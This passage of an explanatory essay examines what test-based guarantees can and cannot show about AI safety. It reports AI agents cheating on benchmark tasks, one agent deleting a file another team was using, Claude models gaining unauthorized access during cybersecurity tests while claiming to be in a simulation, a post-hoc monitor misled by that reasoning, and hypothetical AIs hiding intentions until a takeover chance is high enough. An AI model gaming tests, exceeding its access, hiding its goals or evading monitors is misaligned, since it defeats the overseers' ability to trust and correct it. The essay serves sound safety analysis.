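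Most of the evidence for the theorem comes from controlled settings. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which the amount of novelty in the training data affected hallucination as the theorem predicts.

### High scores from cheating

An agent can also earn a high score by doing something its developers didn't want. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A certificate for the pass rate would be valid, but that rate is about 15 points higher than the rate of solving tasks without cheating, which is what most readers have in mind. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a stricter prompt increased it for four models.

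In Vaid's experiments with the faulty test, only a cheating agent could pass, so certifying a higher pass rate would mean certifying more cheating.

Developers can instead measure cheating directly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which a score based only on free space would have counted as a success.

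The differences between models are large, but the low rates are less certain than they look. Faisal writes that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Repeated runs show how an agent behaves in that scenario but are weak evidence of how it behaves in others. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of ordinary tasks, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of about 25% on GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate on such tasks, and a sharper inequality would give about 14%. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so even these bounds do not strictly apply to the tasks that users assign.

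### Equal scores, different reasons

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on some distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that detected eye disease likewise did about equally well on images from familiar cameras but performed differently on images from a type of camera absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, because the training data and the test score did not determine which of these networks training would produce.

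In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied a similar problem in agents, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

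An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can make exactly the same moves on the original levels. If they do, they get the same certificate, as do the two pet classifiers that differ only at night.

Rohin Shah and colleagues gave an example with a language model the same year. They gave the model worked examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before computing a sum. Every example had at least one unknown. When the model was then given 6 + 2, which has none, it still asked a question first.

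Later work on language models has examined whether cheating on one task predicts behavior on others. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports a similar inference from Gray Swan's tests. These findings make the inference more plausible, but a certificate for the low-stakes tasks does not cover the high-stakes ones.

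These theorems can certify any bounded score, so when a certificate covers the wrong thing, the solution is often a better score. Engineers can penalize wrong guesses, audit runs for cheating, or test the game agent on levels with the coin in random places. Each change brings the score closer to the property people care about.

The reply works less well for the reasons behind a model's behavior. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is trying to deceive its users. They could certify how often the detector flags deception. To bound how often the model is deceptive, they would have to add the rate at which the detector misses deception, just as the engineers added the 3% of wrong labels. Measuring that rate requires cases in which someone already knows what the model is trying to do. Researchers can create such cases by training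 models to deceive, but they would still have to assume that the detector works as well on deception that wasn't deliberately trained in.

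## What the bounds add to the argument about testing powerful AI

Developers can safely test an AI system only where its failures do limited damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that such tests cannot show how a system will behave once it can do irreversible harm. In *A Closer Look at Before And After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before any AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers have to align an AI (give it goals people can live with) beforehand, and its good behavior must then carry over to conditions in which nobody could test it.

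In their example, someone wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Bob could first serve as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his restraint there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes the same problem in machine-learning terms. Alignment achieved in safe conditions has to hold after "a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions". He adds that greater intelligence is itself a shift, because it opens up options that a weaker system did not have. Some problems, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is, may therefore first appear at a dangerous level of ability.

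In his 2020 exchange with Shah, Hubinger used learning theory to make the related point that a network with zero training error could behave in any way outside the training distribution. How it behaves there depends on the inductive biases of its training, meaning the tendency of training to find some of the many networks that fit the data rather than others.

Together these points make the following argument.

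1. People test a powerful AI system only in conditions where its failures are not disastrous.
2. Conditions in which the system could do irreversible harm differ from the test conditions in ways that may change its behavior.
3. A generalization bound limits the average loss only under the sampled conditions, unless someone assumes a limit on how far the new conditions differ.
4. So no bound computed from the tests alone limits the chance that the system fails the first time it could do irreversible harm.

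The conclusion follows from the premises, but only the premise about bounds comes from learning theory. The two pet classifiers with the same certificate illustrate that premise. The premises about testing and about dangerous conditions are empirical, and critics dispute both.

Assuming a small shift does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose an agent gets a real opportunity to do irreversible harm in one task in a million, and its other tasks resemble the tests. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is one in a million, so the certified failure rate rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The certificate would be correct even if the agent failed at every such opportunity.

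### Small steps toward danger

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes the sharp line between before and after. Barak argues that AI abilities grow continuously, though exponentially, and that people use each generation in the real world. The example would then have many Bobs. One would do an intern's job, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a town. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak considers this very unlikely and expects to see increasingly large failures along the way.

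The bounds show how staged deployment can limit a model's failure rate. Suppose conditions at consecutive stages differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.02. If engineers test a new model in the current conditions and certify a failure rate of at most 1%, its failure rate in the next stage is at most 3%. If they moved the same model through 50 stages without testing it again, the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. If they certify the 1% rate again at every stage, the bound for the next stage stays at 3%.

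This works well if people can correct each failure before the next stage, but less well if one failure ends the process. With a 2% chance of an irreversible failure at each stage, the chance of at least one in 50 stages is 64%. A commenter on Barak's post writes that "you can only lose once in a repeated game", and that success with last year's model does not make up for failure with this year's.

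Small increases in ability may also produce a large change in behavior. Another commenter imagines an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which does nothing for 22 days because it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%. A cautious company might trick some copies into overestimating their chances by five points, so that they act on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. The company could learn from a failed attempt, but it would risk the attempt succeeding, and it doesn't know the threshold in advance.

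Barak replies that an AI with hidden goals would probably want other things besides taking over the world, and would reveal itself by pursuing them. There would also be many copies of the AI and several competing companies, so even if every copy calculated correctly, people would probably catch some of them.

The cases researchers can study may also be the wrong ones. Suppose AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study hidden intentions only in AIs below the first level, and their methods would have to keep working up to the second. Just below the first level, they could not tell whether a training method had removed an AI's bad intentions or made the AI better at hiding them, because the measured rate of misbehavior would fall in both cases.

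Barak does not expect developers to succeed by default, but he thinks that if they fail, they will have "had many shots and missed them all". He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about whether early failures will resemble the decisive one closely enough to be useful. The old data cannot show whether they will, just as daylight photographs could not show how well a network would do at night.

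### Tests that turned out to be real

Developers can also try to make tests resemble the dangerous conditions, for example by convincing a system that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such simulations are possible in principle. But developers would need a theory of how the system thinks to judge whether a simulated chance affects it as a real one would, and nobody could safely test that theory in the real case.

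In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that complicate both sides of this dispute. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The testers believed that failure would be harmless, and it was not. (In a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given a model internet access on purpose, and it took unauthorized actions there.)

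The claim that people test only where failure is harmless describes what testers intend, but accidents can make it false. Such accidents provide evidence from real conditions, but nobody could deliberately collect the same kind of evidence about a catastrophe.

The incidents also show that a system may not change its behavior when it enters real conditions. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. Researchers later reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. The model's behavior hardly changed when the environment looked more real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped by itself when it recognized its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

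This is nearly the reverse of the worry about Bob, who behaves well in the test and badly in office. The model did harm while stating that nothing was at stake, so a simulation can make a system look worse than it would be in conditions it recognized as real. The incidents don't show how a system would behave if it recognized a real chance to escape human control.

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A low average rate of misbehavior would not have revealed the risk either, because such runs were rare. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which comprised six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500.

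Afterwards, the researchers built a simulated version of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. With 150 independent runs, Hoeffding's margin is about 10 points. But in every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and that belief was correct. More runs would shrink the margin but would not show what the models would do if they believed everything was real. The researchers also don't know how often users create such situations, so they cannot use these rates to calculate a failure rate for ordinary use.

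### Checks that continue during use

Random checks during use sample real conditions, but they come too late to stop a single decisive action. If people check 1% of an agent's actions, such an action also has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

A monitor that examines every action and can block it before it happens is a better defense. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the most serious one. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

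The mistaken claim that the environment was simulated thus accompanied the harmful actions and disabled a safeguard against them. This matters for developers who rely on several layers of protection. As Dung and Mai (2026) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the layers add little protection if they tend to fail in the same cases. The same is true of Butler and Finelli's separately written programs. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the seven alignment techniques they analyzed share many ways of failing.

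### Why a missing certificate does not make failure likely

The argument about testing rules out one kind of assurance, but it does not show that a powerful AI system will probably fail. The bounds are compatible with either a low or a high failure rate in the new conditions. One commenter on Barak's post points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky goes much further and predicts that present techniques will almost certainly lead to everyone's death. His prediction needs other premises, which he assumes, such as that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that gaining power would help it achieve most goals. One can therefore accept everything the bounds imply about tests and still reject his prediction. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a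 misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

Engineers who build spacecraft and reactors also can't sample the most important conditions beforehand, so they rely on physical theory, component tests and large safety margins. Barak complains that the book discusses reactor and spacecraft accidents but not the many successes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but they attribute this to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think the field of AI lacks. Both sides therefore accept that understanding can partly substitute for a representative sample, but they disagree about how much understanding AI researchers have.

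Critics also object that no evidence could count against the pessimists. Barak calls their view anti-empirical because they can dismiss any success as coming from the time before AI becomes powerful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar charge in its title. One commenter on Barak's post replied that failure rates near zero on today's safety tests, or a complete understanding of the smallest GPT-2, would make them more optimistic, but admitted that neither would probably change their overall view. Another commenter warned that researchers who try to drive measured failures to zero may mistake falling rates for progress.

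### Other evidence and what it assumes

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity, so it might reveal dangerous tendencies that have not yet affected behavior. But it can predict behavior in new conditions only if the internal patterns keep their meaning there. Dung and Mai note that some of these techniques might fail if important behaviors have no stable internal representation. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that a mind may change considerably as it becomes more intelligent. At present, such evidence is often only suggestive. In Anthropic's assessment, for example, the internal activity of Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

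Formal verification promises a guarantee without sampling. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which combine three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

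Suppose a program controls the two doors of an airlock. Engineers could prove that it never opens both at once for any possible sequence of commands, including untested ones. The premise about sampled conditions does not apply to such a proof. But if the world model assumes that the door sensors work and one sticks, both doors may open even though the proof is correct.

Critics have focused on this gap. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people most want to exclude involve physical systems, such as human bodies, that are too complex to model precisely enough. Dung and Mai add that a specification may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes, or that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use. Engineers can test a world model against observations, but those observations again come from conditions people have been able to sample.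 The method looks most promising where the specification is simple and the environment is tightly controlled.

Developers can also look at trends across generations of models. Anthropic scored models from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. Most models from the Claude 4 series onward averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and the two newest averaged about 1.6 and 1.7. This supports Barak's view that developers can learn from each generation.

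The trend was not smooth. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about 2.4, but Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, scored about 4. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had dropped some of the training tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, partly because staff found the version trained without them more usable. The alignment tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, so it saw the trend only in hindsight.

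Extrapolating a trend assumes that the next model comes from a similar process and that developers are measuring the right tendency. There are also few generations to extrapolate from. If eight generations in a row had caused no irreversible disaster, and we could treat them as independent draws from one distribution, the exact binomial bound would still allow a 31% chance that the next generation would cause one.

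### From evaluation to deployment in official reports

The main international review of AI safety research, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reliable testing before deployment has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report calls the difference between benchmark results and real-world risk an "evaluation gap". More than 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations.

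They do not infer from this gap that disaster is likely, and they recommend no specific policies. They describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. In a preliminary report published in July, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (UN, 2026).

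In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. One common approach is the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Developers can then prepare before any harm occurs, but if tests miss the ability, the safeguards may never take effect.

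Developers can reduce that danger by taking precautions when tests are inconclusive, rather than waiting until a test finds a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards.
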